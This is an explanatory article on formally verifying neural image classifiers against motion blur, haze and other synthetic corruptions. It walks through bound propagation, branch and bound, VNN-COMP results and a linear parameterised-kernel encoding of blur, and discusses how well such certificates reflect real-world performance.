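# Verifying neural networks against motion blur and other natural image corruptions, and what the certificates say about real-world performance

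## What does it mean to verify an image classifier?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on a whole set of inputs at once. For an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes such as "stop sign" and "speed limit", the usual question is whether a limited change to a picture can alter the class it is given. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) traces the first attempt to 2001, on networks with a single hidden layer, and the first verification of non-trivial networks to about 2017. Early work let each pixel vary a little, independently of the others. Researchers later added changes with a physical meaning, including brightness, rotation, haze and camera shake, according to *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised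 Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2024).

### Classifiers and local robustness

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A classifier is a function f that takes such a list and returns one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. It computes these scores with layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and usually applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces a negative total with 0 and leaves a positive one unchanged.

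Nobody can write down a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat, so nobody can prove that a classifier recognises cats. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, a textbook, starts from this difficulty and concludes that verification has to work with narrower properties that people are able to define. The most studied of these is local robustness. Take an image a whose correct class is k, and a perturbation set S(a), meaning all the altered versions of a that the verifier must consider. The network is locally robust at a if

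fₖ(x) > fⱼ(x) for every image x in S(a) and every other class j.

In words: for every image in the set, the correct score stays highest. The most common choice of S(a) lets each pixel move up or down by at most a small amount ε (epsilon):

S(a) = { x : |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i }.

This set is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) also requires x to be a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1.

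With ε = 0.1, the set includes the digit slightly brightened, the digit slightly darkened, and every speckled mixture of the two. It excludes the same digit with one white dot on its black background, because the dot changes a pixel by 1. Raising ε to 1 would include the dot, but also the all-black and all-white images, which show no digit. Albarghouthi uses this example to recommend a different measure of distance for small, bright defects. People therefore choose the perturbation set separately from the network's design. The inequality above works for any set, including all blurred versions of the image a, once someone has expressed blur in a form that a verifier accepts.

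All the comparisons can be combined into one number, the margin m(x), which is the correct score minus the highest of the other scores. Local robustness then means that the smallest value of m(x) over S(a) is greater than zero, so verification becomes a search for a minimum.

### Three verdicts

A verifier receives the network, the image and the perturbation set, and returns one of three answers, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes as 1, −1 and 0. The first, robust, means that the verifier has a proof. The second, non-robust, means that it has found a counterexample, an image in S(a) to which the network gives a different class. The third means that it has neither, most often because it reached its time limit. Many papers write UNSAT for robust and SAT for non-robust because the tools phrase the task as a list of conditions for a counterexample. If nothing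 can satisfy the conditions, the network is robust.

Showing that a case is robust takes far more work than showing that it is not. One misclassified image from the set is enough to prove non-robustness, and anyone with a copy of the network can check it in a fraction of a second. A proof of robustness has to cover every image in the set. If pixels are real numbers, there are infinitely many. If pixels take the 256 levels of an ordinary image file, the number is finite but still too large to check one by one. With ε = 0.1, each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit can take at least 26 values, which makes more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ images. Bunel and colleagues stress that a verifier must show that no counterexample can exist, which is a much stronger claim than that a search found none.

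VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, treats a reported violation differently from a claim that none exists. When two tools disagree, the burden of proof lies with the tool that reports a violation, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). That tool must supply the input that causes the violation, and the organisers run the network on it themselves. No comparable check exists for a claim that there is no violation, because the competition does not yet require tools to output their proofs in a form that others could inspect. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a right one.

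A "robust" verdict therefore depends on the verifier's code being correct, and also on its arithmetic. Most methods assume exact real numbers, while the network computes with rounded ones. When an image is very close to the boundary between two classes, rounding can decide the outcome, and Ladner and colleagues concede that their fixed reference software makes such cases reproducible but not meaningful. This is a reason to be careful with margins near zero, but not to doubt most verdicts, since the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 cases in the main track with one answer marked incorrect.

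### Bound propagation

How can a finite computation cover infinitely many images? The basic technique is bound propagation: computing a guaranteed range for each neuron, layer by layer, from the range of the input. A toy network from Bunel and colleagues is small enough to do by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between −2 and 2, and two ReLU neurons:

u = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

v = max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

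The output is t = −u − v, and the task is to prove that t is always greater than −5.

The sum x₁ + x₂ ranges from −4 to 4. The ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so the neuron u lies between 0 and 4. These bounds are exact because some input reaches each end. The same steps give exact bounds of 0 and 4 for v. Combining the bounds allows u and v both to be 4, so t could be as low as −8. The proof fails because −8 is below −5.

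The property is still true. The neuron u is positive only when x₁ + x₂ is positive, and v only when x₁ + x₂ is negative, so one of them is always zero and t never falls below −4. The computed range was too wide because the last step combined the ranges of u and v as if they did not depend on the same inputs, which allowed a combination that no input produces. Albarghouthi gives an even simpler example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 the computed range is −1 to 1. In a deep network, such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

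Better bounds preserve some of the lost connection between u and v. When a ReLU's input s can lie anywhere between −4 and 4, its graph bends at zero and can be enclosed in a triangle. In the toy network, where s = x₁ + x₂, the upper edges of the triangles give u ≤ (s + 4)/2 and v ≤ (4 − s)/2. Adding these inequalities cancels s and leaves u + v ≤ 4, so t ≥ −4, which completes the proof. The drawback is that the verifier must handle linear inequalities instead of pairs of numbers. Only unstable neurons, whose input range includes both signs, need the triangle. If the range lies entirely on one side of zero, the neuron is stable, and the verifier can treat its ReLU as a straight line without losing precision. Tjeng and colleagues attribute much of their success on networks with over 100,000 ReLUs to the large share that were stable.

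The final step in verifying a classifier is to compare the guaranteed ranges of its class scores. Suppose the correct class has a range of 0.3 to 0.4 and its only rival has a range of 0.1 to 0.2. The correct class then scores higher for every input the ranges cover, which proves that the classifier labels all of them correctly. If the correct class had a range of 0.15 to 0.4, the two ranges would overlap and the result would be inconclusive. The overlap does not prove that any input is misclassified, because the calculated ranges may be wider than the range of scores the network can produce.

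### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose to decide, a verifier can split the problem into pieces and bound each one separately. The table shows this for the toy network, using only the simple ranges that failed above.

| Inputs considered | Range of u | Range of v | Lower bound on t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | −8 |
| x₁ ≥ 0 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 | −6 |
| x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 | 0 to 4 | 0 | −4 |
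| x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | −4 |

One cut is not enough, since −6 is still below −5. After the second cut, both quarters pass. The half with x₁ ≤ 0 is a mirror image, so its two quarters also pass, which proves the property for the whole square.

In branch and bound, the verifier keeps a list of open subproblems. It takes one, splits it, and computes a lower bound on the margin for each part. If the bound is above zero, that part contains no counterexample and the verifier drops it from the list. Meanwhile, the verifier also tests concrete inputs, and it stops if it finds one with a margin of zero or less, which is a counterexample. If the list becomes empty, the verifier has proved that no counterexample exists.

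There are two common ways to split. Input splitting cuts the range of an input, as in the table. Neuron splitting treats negative and positive inputs to an unstable ReLU as separate cases, and the ReLU is a straight line in each. Brückner and Lomuscio note that input splitting works well when the perturbation has few dimensions and badly when it has many. A small colour photograph has 3,072 input numbers, so cutting each range in half once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Neuron splitting can also produce too many cases, since k unstable neurons can give up to 2ᵏ combinations. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, cite proofs that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

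### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier that computes bounds once and stops is incomplete, which means it can certify some robust images but returns no decision on the rest. Given enough time, a complete verifier finds a proof or a counterexample for every image. The usual way to build one is to add branch and bound to an incomplete method. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, except that its user can raise the limit to settle more cases.

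Results from the 2026 competition give an idea of the gap. One set of problems uses 200 images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, with a limit of 100 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which uses branch and bound, proved 127 cases, refuted 33 and left 40 undecided. SuperSimple, a deliberately plain tool that looks for a counterexample and then computes bounds without splitting, also refuted 33 but proved none. The designers of the set had removed the images that a basic bounding method could certify, so the zero exaggerates the difference between the tools. On a set of malware-classification problems, SuperSimple proved 120 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 121. The later comparison of verifiers discusses how far undecided cases reflect the network and how far they reflect the tool.

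### Proof, testing and two kinds of accuracy

The usual way to examine a classifier is to run it on a few thousand blurred pictures and count the errors. Bunel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra on the limits of this approach: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". An adversarial attack, which follows the network's gradients towards a wrong answer, is a far more efficient test than random sampling, but it can also miss errors. Tjeng and colleagues found more counterexamples with their complete verifier than a strong attack did. VNN-COMP now includes networks with deliberately planted counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding, in order to catch tools that wrongly report a proof.

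Testing and verification also measure different quantities. Testing on corrupted images gives average accuracy, whereas verification concerns the worst case, where an image counts as correct only if the network classifies every version in S(a) correctly. If a network correctly classifies 99 of every 100 blurred versions of each image, its average accuracy is 99 per cent but its worst-case accuracy is zero. Ordinary training aims to improve the average, so nothing in it pushes worst-case accuracy up.

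The standard summary of worst-case performance is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves locally robust. Tjeng and colleagues were the first to determine worst-case accuracy exactly for an MNIST classifier. At ε = 0.1, they found counterexamples for 4.38 per cent of the test images and certificates for all the others. Such complete results remain unusual on harder images. Ladner and colleagues list a network trained for verifiability on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, that classifies 83.54 per cent of the unaltered test images correctly. With ε = 2/255, a change of two brightness levels out of 255, its certified accuracy is 66.04 per cent, and the verifier timed out on another 6.58 per cent of the images after 1,000 seconds each. The network's true worst-case accuracy therefore lies between 66.04 and 72.62 per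 cent.

Each certificate behind such a percentage concerns one image and one perturbation set. A proof for one photograph of a stop sign does not extend to another photograph of the same sign taken a metre further on. Certified accuracy on a test set can be used to estimate certified accuracy on new images, but the estimate is statistical and assumes that the new images resemble the test images. A certificate also does not carry over to a different perturbation set. The network may still misclassify the MNIST digits that Tjeng and colleagues certified at ε = 0.1 if a single white dot is added, or if a blur changes pixel values along a stroke's edge by more than 0.1.

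## Why are verifiers run on synthetic corruptions such as motion blur?

Motion blur occurs when the camera or its subject moves while the shutter is open, spreading light from one point of the scene across a row of pixels. To verify that a classifier tolerates it, researchers usually take a sharp test image, compute blurred versions with a formula, and look for a proof that covers every version. This computed imitation of natural blur is called a synthetic corruption. Researchers use it instead of photographing moving things and counting the classifier's errors for reasons that have to do with both cameras and what a proof requires.

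### Pixel noise is a poor model of a camera

The ℓ∞ ball lets every pixel change independently of its neighbours. In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) object that research on such changes assumes an attacker who can set any pixel to any value, which is often unrealistic. Natural corruptions change pixels together, and often by a lot. For example, white haze at half density turns a black pixel (value 0) mid-grey (value 0.5).

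A ball wide enough to include the hazy image also includes pictures that show nothing, as it did for the MNIST digit. At radius 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same grey picture, with every pixel at 0.5, so no network could be robust at both a stop sign and a speed limit sign.

A network's robustness to small pixel changes is also a poor guide to its robustness to haze. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested two small networks that read speed signs, measuring for each image the smallest pixel change and the thinnest haze that made each network fail. On one image, network 1B withstood larger pixel changes than network 1A (up to 0.006 against 0.002) but less haze (0.525 against 0.623 on a scale from 0 to 1). On another, both networks failed at a pixel change of 0.002, but 1A tolerated twice as much haze as 1B. These results show that the two rankings can disagree,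 but the published figures cover only six images selected from 30, so they can't establish how often this happens.

### A proof needs a rule for membership

Testing a network on a set of blurred photographs covers only those photographs, not the same scene with slightly faster movement. To cover the cases in between, a verifier needs a rule that defines exactly which images belong to the perturbation set.

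The rule must also take a form that the verifier can process. Tjeng and colleagues required the altered images to form a union of polytopes, which are flat-sided regions described by linear inequalities, such as the ℓ∞ ball. They noted in 2017 that their verifier could also handle convolutions of the original image if the resulting images met the same condition, but they reported no experiment on this. A convolution replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours, which is how programs compute blur.

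In the same year, Pei and colleagues found a way to cover a whole range of alterations without inequalities. Their tool, VeriVis, handles twelve transformations: average smoothing, median smoothing, erosion, dilation, contrast, brightness, occlusion, rotation, shear, scaling, translation and reflection. There are infinitely many angles of rotation, but pixel positions and brightness levels are whole numbers, so many nearby angles give the same picture after rounding. VeriVis works out the parameter values at which the rounded picture changes and runs the network once for each. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, it needs at most 95,496 angles to cover every rotation between −2 and 2 degrees.

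The number of pictures to check grows only as a polynomial in the number of pixels, n, and is proportional to n for smoothing, n² for rotation and n³ for shear. If every pixel of a greyscale image could change freely, there would be 256ⁿ pictures. VeriVis needs only a network's outputs, not its weights, so Pei and colleagues could also run it on commercial image-recognition services, including those of Google and Amazon.

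VeriVis blurs an image by smoothing over a square of pixels, which has a size but no direction, so this is not motion blur. Squares with sides of 2 to 10 pixels give only nine blurred versions of each image. In a test on ten images, ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, changed its answer on an average of six of the nine. A larger test used 100,000 images and MobileNet, a network that classifies 70.7 per cent of the unaltered images correctly. MobileNet kept its original answer under every size of median smoothing on only 28.5 per cent of the images.

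Enumerating every corrupted version of an image takes a lot of computation when corruptions are combined, because the numbers of settings multiply. Nine smoothing sizes, 200 brightness levels and 400 shifts produce 720,000 versions of a single image.

### Haze, the easy case

DeepCert brought a natural corruption to a verifier that reasons about the network's equations. Its formula for haze applies to every pixel value x in the original image:

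x′ = (1 − h)x + hC

Here C is the colour of the haze and h is its density. (The original uses ε for h.) At h = 0 the image is unchanged, and at h = 1 it is a solid block of colour. x and C are known, so h is the only unknown. Rearranging gives x′ = x + h(C − x), so with white haze (C = 1) a pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.2 + 0.8h. As h increases, each pixel's value changes at a constant rate, C − x. All the hazy versions of an image therefore lie on one line segment, which is one of the simplest polytopes.

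Paterson and colleagues passed this segment to Marabou, a complete verifier, as a list of conditions: h lies between 0 and some maximum p, each pixel follows the haze formula, the network computes its scores from those pixels, and some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. An UNSAT result means that the network is robust to every density up to p. A binary search over p then finds the density at which the network first fails. On the 30 images they tried, this density matched the one they had found by testing. The proofs also ruled out failures at lower densities that the tests had skipped.

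DeepCert also covers contrast and blur, but only by testing. Its blur is Gaussian, an out-of-focus softening whose weights follow a bell curve. The width of the bell grows with the strength of the blur, and the weights depend on that width through an exponential, so the blurred images trace a curve and not a straight line. Contrast looks just as awkward, because the formula divides by 1 − h:

x′ = (x − 0.5h) / (1 − h), limited to the range 0 to 1.

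But substituting g = 1/(1 − h) removes the difficulty here. The expression before limiting becomes 0.5 + g(x − 0.5), which is linear in g, and two ReLUs can do the limiting. Whether a corruption counts as verifiable can therefore depend on which variable is used to describe it. Motion blur needs a similar change of variable, which the next section derives.

### Fewer unknowns

A corruption defined by a formula usually has few parameters. *Estimation of non-uniform motion blur using a patch-based regression convolutional neural network* (2024) describes blur from straight movement with two numbers, length and angle. Fixing the angle and length and varying only the strength leaves one parameter. Having so few parameters suits input splitting, which works best in few dimensions.

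*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) offers an industrial test of how much the number of unknowns matters. It verifies part of an airborne wildfire detector built by the defence company Elbit Systems. The network receives two small infrared frames, 1,250 numbers in all, and returns a score for the presence of a fire. One property is that making the fire signal up to twice as strong should never lower the score, so the only unknown is how much stronger the signal becomes. The other is that the score should stay above the alarm threshold whatever the values of four unknowns: the fire's horizontal and vertical position within a pixel, the spread of the sensor's blur and the fire's intensity.

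| Property | Unknowns | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger signal never lowers the score | 1 | 1,134 | 877 | 0 |
| The alarm survives any sensor blur | 4 | 548 | 212 | 1,251 |

The verifier settled each query about signal strength within five minutes. It had four hours for each blur query and still left most undecided. (The text gives the number of blur queries as 1,698, but the three outcomes add up to 2,011.) The rows differ in more than dimension, because the blur queries include an extra network that generates the blur. Refaeli and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to both the structure of the property and its dimension. Four unknowns are still far fewer than 1,250, so having few parameters helps, but it does not guarantee an easy problem.

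### Counterexamples an engineer can read

Synthetic corruptions give engineers counterexamples they can act on, because each one can be described by its settings, such as "this sign is misread at haze density 0.45" or "this one fails at this angle and strength". A counterexample from an ℓ∞ ball is less useful because it typically looks like the original picture with faint speckle. Paterson and colleagues say that thresholds such as the haze density can help engineers choose between networks. Their most accurate network on clear images, at 98.8 per cent, did worse than a slightly less accurate one once the haze density passed about 0.7, and they suggest that a system with a haze sensor could switch from one to the other.

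Engineers at Elbit trace counterexamples to particular background textures or fire patterns, then collect matching training data. Pei and colleagues retrained a network on the failures VeriVis found, which cut the number of violations by up to 60.2 per cent. They measured this reduction on ten images and the same kinds of transformation, so it is evidence that engineers can repair synthetic failures, but not yet that the network copes better with real corruptions.

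A counterexample at strength 0.6 does not show that the network is safe below 0.6, though it is easy to read it that way. Only a proof over the whole range below 0.6 can establish that it is safe there. Pei and colleagues plotted failures for two transformations. With smoothing, one image failed at every size above a threshold, but failures under changes of brightness followed no obvious pattern.

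### Why motion blur in particular?

Motion blur is common wherever cameras move, and changing the camera's settings does not easily remove it. *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) measures how badly it can mislead a classifier. Its attack separates the main object from the background, shifts each along a straight path, and adds up the shifted copies to imitate an open shutter. It uses the network's gradients to find the shifts and copy weights that mislead the network most. Against Inception-v3, a standard photograph classifier, the attack succeeded on 65.6 per cent of images, compared with 34.7 per cent for Gaussian blur and 30.0 per cent for defocus blur. It was most effective when the movement ran at about 45 degrees.

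The comparison favours motion blur, because the attack tuned that blur to each image while the Gaussian and defocus blurs had a fixed size. A real shutter may also be unable to produce the tuned weights. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in a driving simulator with 70 cars, using equal weights and moving the simulated camera along the path that the attack had computed. The resulting pictures fooled Inception-v3 in 85.3 per cent of cases, but three other networks in only 9.7 to 14.6 per cent. The attack also worked in a single demonstration with a mobile phone and a cup.

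These numbers show that harmful movements exist, but not that they are frequent. The weak transfer to other networks suggests that the damage comes from particular movements that differ between networks. A random sample of blurred pictures can easily miss these movements, which is a reason to check the whole set.

### ImageNet-C and the habit of grading

Evidence about typical blur comes from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that also shaped how researchers describe corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 synthetic corruptions to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur (including motion blur), weather and digital effects such as compression. Each has five severities, which makes 75 altered versions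 of the validation set. They say they fixed the list to stop researchers from changing the test or picking the corruptions on which their own method did well. For the same reason, networks are not supposed to train on these corruptions.

The score for one corruption adds up a network's error rates at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

corruption error = 100 × (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet).

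The mean corruption error is the average score over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7 overall and 78 on motion blur. On clean images it made 55 per cent as many errors as AlexNet (23.9 against 43.5 per cent), so it lost much of its advantage over AlexNet on motion-blurred images.

Researchers still grade corruptions by type and severity. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), for example, uses motion blur at severities 1, 3 and 5 on CIFAR-10 images. Scores have since improved a great deal. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a family of image models trained without human labels, reports 19.6 on ImageNet-C for its largest model, compared with 22.7 and 30.0 for the rival models PEcore and SigLIP 2. If these scores follow the 2019 formula, the best model makes about a fifth as many errors as AlexNet. That model has 7 billion parameters,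 whereas the wildfire detector that took hours to verify has 92,481.

ImageNet-C measures average performance at five fixed severity levels. Verification also uses a named corruption with an adjustable strength, but it checks the worst case over a continuous range of strengths. A later section discusses whether scores on synthetic corruptions carry over to real photographs.

### Did convenience choose the targets?

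There is some evidence that verifiers work on haze and simple blur because those are the corruptions they can handle. Only one of DeepCert's three corruptions reached the verifier, and its formula was already linear. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that realistic haze needs a more complex model. They treat haze as uniform, although in a real scene distant objects fade more than near ones. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a literature survey, quotes the complaint that benchmarks such as ImageNet-C often underestimate robustness, because they give a model no prior knowledge of a corruption even if it meets the same one repeatedly.

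The usual defense of synthetic corruptions is that they expose a network's weaknesses even when they match real corruptions imperfectly. This is more convincing for counterexamples than for proofs, because an engineer can look at a counterexample and judge whether the camera could produce a similar image. A proof can't be checked this way, and it gives no assurance about any camera effect that the corruption formula leaves out, however many images it covers.

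Refaeli and colleagues instead started from the camera, using a blur function that the sensor's manufacturer had supplied and validated with laboratory measurements. The function was too complicated for a verifier, so they trained a small network to imitate it and placed that network in front of the detector. On held-out data the imitation's error was smaller than the sensor's own noise, but proving the imitation's accuracy remains future work. With this more faithful blur model, the verifier also left 62 per cent of the queries undecided.

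## How is motion blur turned into a problem a verifier can solve?

Blurring an image replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so the result depends linearly on the weights. Brückner and Lomuscio's method, published in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in April 2025, uses this fact. It fixes the direction and length of the smear and leaves only the strength z unknown, between 0 (sharp) and 1 (fully blurred). All the blurred versions of an image then lie on one straight line, as the hazy versions did.

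### Convolution

The averaging operation is called convolution, and the grid of weights is the kernel. For an image I and a 3 × 3 kernel K, with the kernel's rows and columns numbered −1, 0 and 1, the new value of the pixel in row i and column j is

(I ∗ K)[i, j] = Σ I[i + k, j + l] · K[k, l], summed over k and l from −1 to 1.

To compute each pixel's new value, a program centres the kernel on that pixel, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the nine products. Where the kernel hangs over the edge of the image, programs usually fill the missing places with zeros. In a colour image, they apply the same kernel separately to the red, green and blue values.

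The kernel below smears an image along the diagonal from top right to bottom left. The piece of an image next to it has a bright stroke running the same way.

```
kernel                 image
 0    0   1/3           0    0   0.9
 0   1/3   0            0   0.9   0
1/3   0    0           0.9   0    0
```

The new centre value is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 = 0.9, so the stroke keeps its brightness. If the three weights lay on the other diagonal, the centre would become (0 + 0.9 + 0)/3 = 0.3. Blur across a stroke spreads it into the background much more than blur along it does, so a classifier may tolerate blur in one direction but not another.

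Brückner and Lomuscio use four blur directions. The kernel shown above is their 45° kernel, and its mirror image is their 135° kernel. Their 0° kernel fills the central column, which smears the image vertically, and their 90° kernel fills the central row, which smears it horizontally.

### A kernel with one unknown

A kernel with a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere leaves an image unchanged. This is the identity kernel. Brückner and Lomuscio want a kernel K(z) that equals the identity at z = 0 and the full blur at z = 1, with each entry changing at a constant rate in between. Each entry then has the form az + b, and its two known values determine a and b. For the 45° kernel:

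- The centre entry falls from 1 to 1/3, so it equals 1 − (2/3)z.
- The two other entries on the diagonal rise from 0 to 1/3, so each equals z/3.
- The remaining six entries stay at 0.

Collecting the rates of change in a grid A and the starting values in a grid B gives K(z) = Az + B:

```
A                      B
 0    0   1/3           0    0    0
 0  −2/3   0            0    1    0
1/3   0    0            0    0    0
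```

For an odd kernel size s, the centre entry is 1 − (1 − 1/s)z and each of the other s − 1 entries on the line is z/s. An even-sized kernel has no central pixel, so the nearest substitute for the identity kernel averages the four middle pixels. That already blurs a small image noticeably, so the experiments use only sizes 3, 5, 7 and 9.

The weights should sum to one at every strength, because otherwise the blur would also brighten or darken the picture. In the example, the entries of A sum to −2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 0 and the entries of B sum to 1, so the entries of K(z) sum to 0 · z + 1 = 1. In general, the sum of the entries has the form az + b. It equals 1 at both z = 0 and z = 1, so a = 0 and b = 1, and the sum is 1 for every z.

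The blur weights are also never negative when z is between 0 and 1, so each blurred pixel is a weighted average of values between 0 and 1 and stays in that range. Sharpening, which Brückner and Lomuscio encode in the same way, can push a bright pixel above 1 because its centre weight is 1 + z and its outer weights are negative.

### From kernel to layer

Substituting K(z) into the definition of convolution gives

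Σ I[i + k, j + l] · (A[k, l] · z + B[k, l]) = z · Σ I[i + k, j + l] · A[k, l] + Σ I[i + k, j + l] · B[k, l],

or, in short,

I ∗ K(z) = (I ∗ A)z + I ∗ B.

The image is fixed during a query, so ordinary image software can compute I ∗ A and I ∗ B as lists of numbers before the verifier starts. Since B is the identity kernel, I ∗ B is the original image. I ∗ A is the rate at which each pixel changes as the strength rises.

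A layer of neurons without ReLUs also multiplies inputs by weights and adds constants. Brückner and Lomuscio therefore place a new layer in front of the classifier. It has a single input, z, and one output per pixel, with I ∗ A as its weights and I ∗ B as its constants. For an MNIST digit, that means 784 weights and 784 constants. The original classifier follows unchanged, and the verifier receives the combined network with the condition that z lies between 0 and some maximum. Because the new layer's weights and constants depend on the image, direction and kernel size, each combination needs its own layer.

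*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) had already encoded alterations as extra layers so that verifiers designed for pixel noise could handle other changes. For blur at a fixed direction and length, the layer is exactly linear and adds no error of its own. Each value of z produces one image, and these images make up the whole perturbation set, so any counterexample is an image that the blur formula produces.

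### A row of three pixels

For example, a row with one bright pixel might have the values (0, 0.9, 0). Horizontal blur of size 3 has the weights z/3, 1 − (2/3)z and z/3. The centre pixel becomes 0.9 × (1 − (2/3)z) = 0.9 − 0.6z, and the left and right pixels each become 0.9 × z/3 = 0.3z. The new layer therefore has the weights (0.3, −0.6, 0.3) and the constants (0, 0.9, 0).

Suppose a toy classifier reports a dot when the centre exceeds the left pixel by more than 0.2. Its margin is

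m = (0.9 − 0.6z) − 0.3z − 0.2 = 0.7 − 0.9z.

| Strength z | Blurred row | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0.9, 0) | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | (0.18, 0.54, 0.18) | 0.16 |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | −0.2 |

If z may go up to 0.6, the smallest margin is 0.16 and the verdict is robust. If z may go up to 1, the verdict is non-robust, and the evenly grey row at z = 1 is a counterexample. The margin reaches zero at z = 7/9, or about 0.78. Finding this threshold takes repeated queries with different maximum strengths, as Paterson and colleagues did for haze, because a single non-robust verdict does not locate it.

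### Why splitting the strength works so well

The toy classifier has no ReLUs, and the values of its two pixels change in opposite directions, so simple ranges give the right answer at once. They are less accurate for a neuron that adds the three pixels. The true total is always 0.9, because the blur only moves light along the row. But when z can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the centre ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 and each neighbour from 0 to 0.3, and adding these ranges gives a total anywhere from 0.3 to 1.5.

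Cutting the range of z in half narrows the computed total to between 0.6 and 1.2 on each half. With n equal pieces, the lower bound is 0.9 − 0.6/n, so proving that the total exceeds 0.8 takes at least seven pieces.

Modern verifiers usually do better than this on the first pass because they carry formulas in z, not just ranges, from layer to layer. Terms in z then cancel correctly, and errors enter only at the unstable ReLUs. Splitting the range of z also removes these errors. In the classifier's first layer, the input to each ReLU is a weighted sum of pixels. Each pixel is linear in z, so the input is too, and it changes sign at most once. The MNIST networks in the experiments have 256 neurons per layer, so splitting the range wherever one of their first-layer inputs changes sign gives at most 257 pieces, and every first-layer ReLU is stable on each piece. If the pixels could vary independently,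 those 256 neurons could produce up to 2²⁵⁶ combinations of signs.

The inputs to neurons in later layers can change sign more often, but the output of a ReLU network along a line is still a series of straight segments. An algorithm in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) finds all the segments exactly. For a fixed number of layers, its worst-case running time grows only polynomially, whereas exact verification of ReLU networks in general is NP-hard. The running time could still grow steeply as networks get deeper.

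Brückner and Lomuscio used Venus, a general verifier, and did not need this algorithm. Venus combines bound propagation with mixed-integer linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints when some unknowns must be whole numbers. With input splitting and a limit of 1,800 seconds per query, none of their queries with these kernels timed out.

Other tools adapt the width of the pieces as they split or process many pieces at once. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) presents VeeP, which chooses the width of the next piece based on its successes and failures with earlier ones. α,β-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor, according to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

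### The earlier method: a range for every pixel

*Towards a Certification of Deep Image Classifiers against Convolutional Attacks* (Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, 2022) tries to cover all kernels of a given size at once. For each pixel, the method records the lowest and highest values in the surrounding window. If a kernel's weights are non-negative and sum to one, the new pixel is a weighted average of the window, so it must lie between these two values. The verifier then lets each pixel vary independently within its range.

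On the row (0, 0.9, 0), with a window three pixels wide, every pixel gets the range 0 to 0.9. The lowest margin combines a centre of 0 with a left pixel of 0.9:

0 − 0.9 − 0.2 = −1.1.

The method therefore can't certify the row at any strength, although the exact calculation proves it robust up to 0.6. The image that gives −1.1 is the original dot moved one pixel to the left. A kernel with all its weight on one side produces this image, so a set that covers every kernel must include it, even though it isn't blurred. The ranges also include the rows (0, 0, 0) and (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), which no single kernel with weights summing to one can make from this dot.

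The same thing happens to handwritten digits. Taking the lowest value in each 3 × 3 window erases any stroke up to two pixels wide on a black background. The perturbation sets of a thinly written 1 and a thinly written 7 therefore both contain the all-black image, so no classifier can be robust on both.

Mziou-Sallami and Adjed tested nine small networks, five on 50 MNIST images and four on 100 CIFAR-10 images. They certified 30 per cent of the correctly classified images in the best case. Brückner and Lomuscio reimplemented the method and ran it on four benchmarks, with four kernel sizes from 3 to 9. The method proved none of the 788 queries, refuted 784 and left 4 undecided.

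Brückner and Lomuscio blame loose bounds and high dimensionality. The looseness that matters most here is in the pixel ranges, not in the verifier's later calculations. A refutation is a concrete image that the network misclassifies, so a more precise verifier would find the same failures. The refutations also don't show that the networks fail under blur, since blur may never produce the misclassified images.

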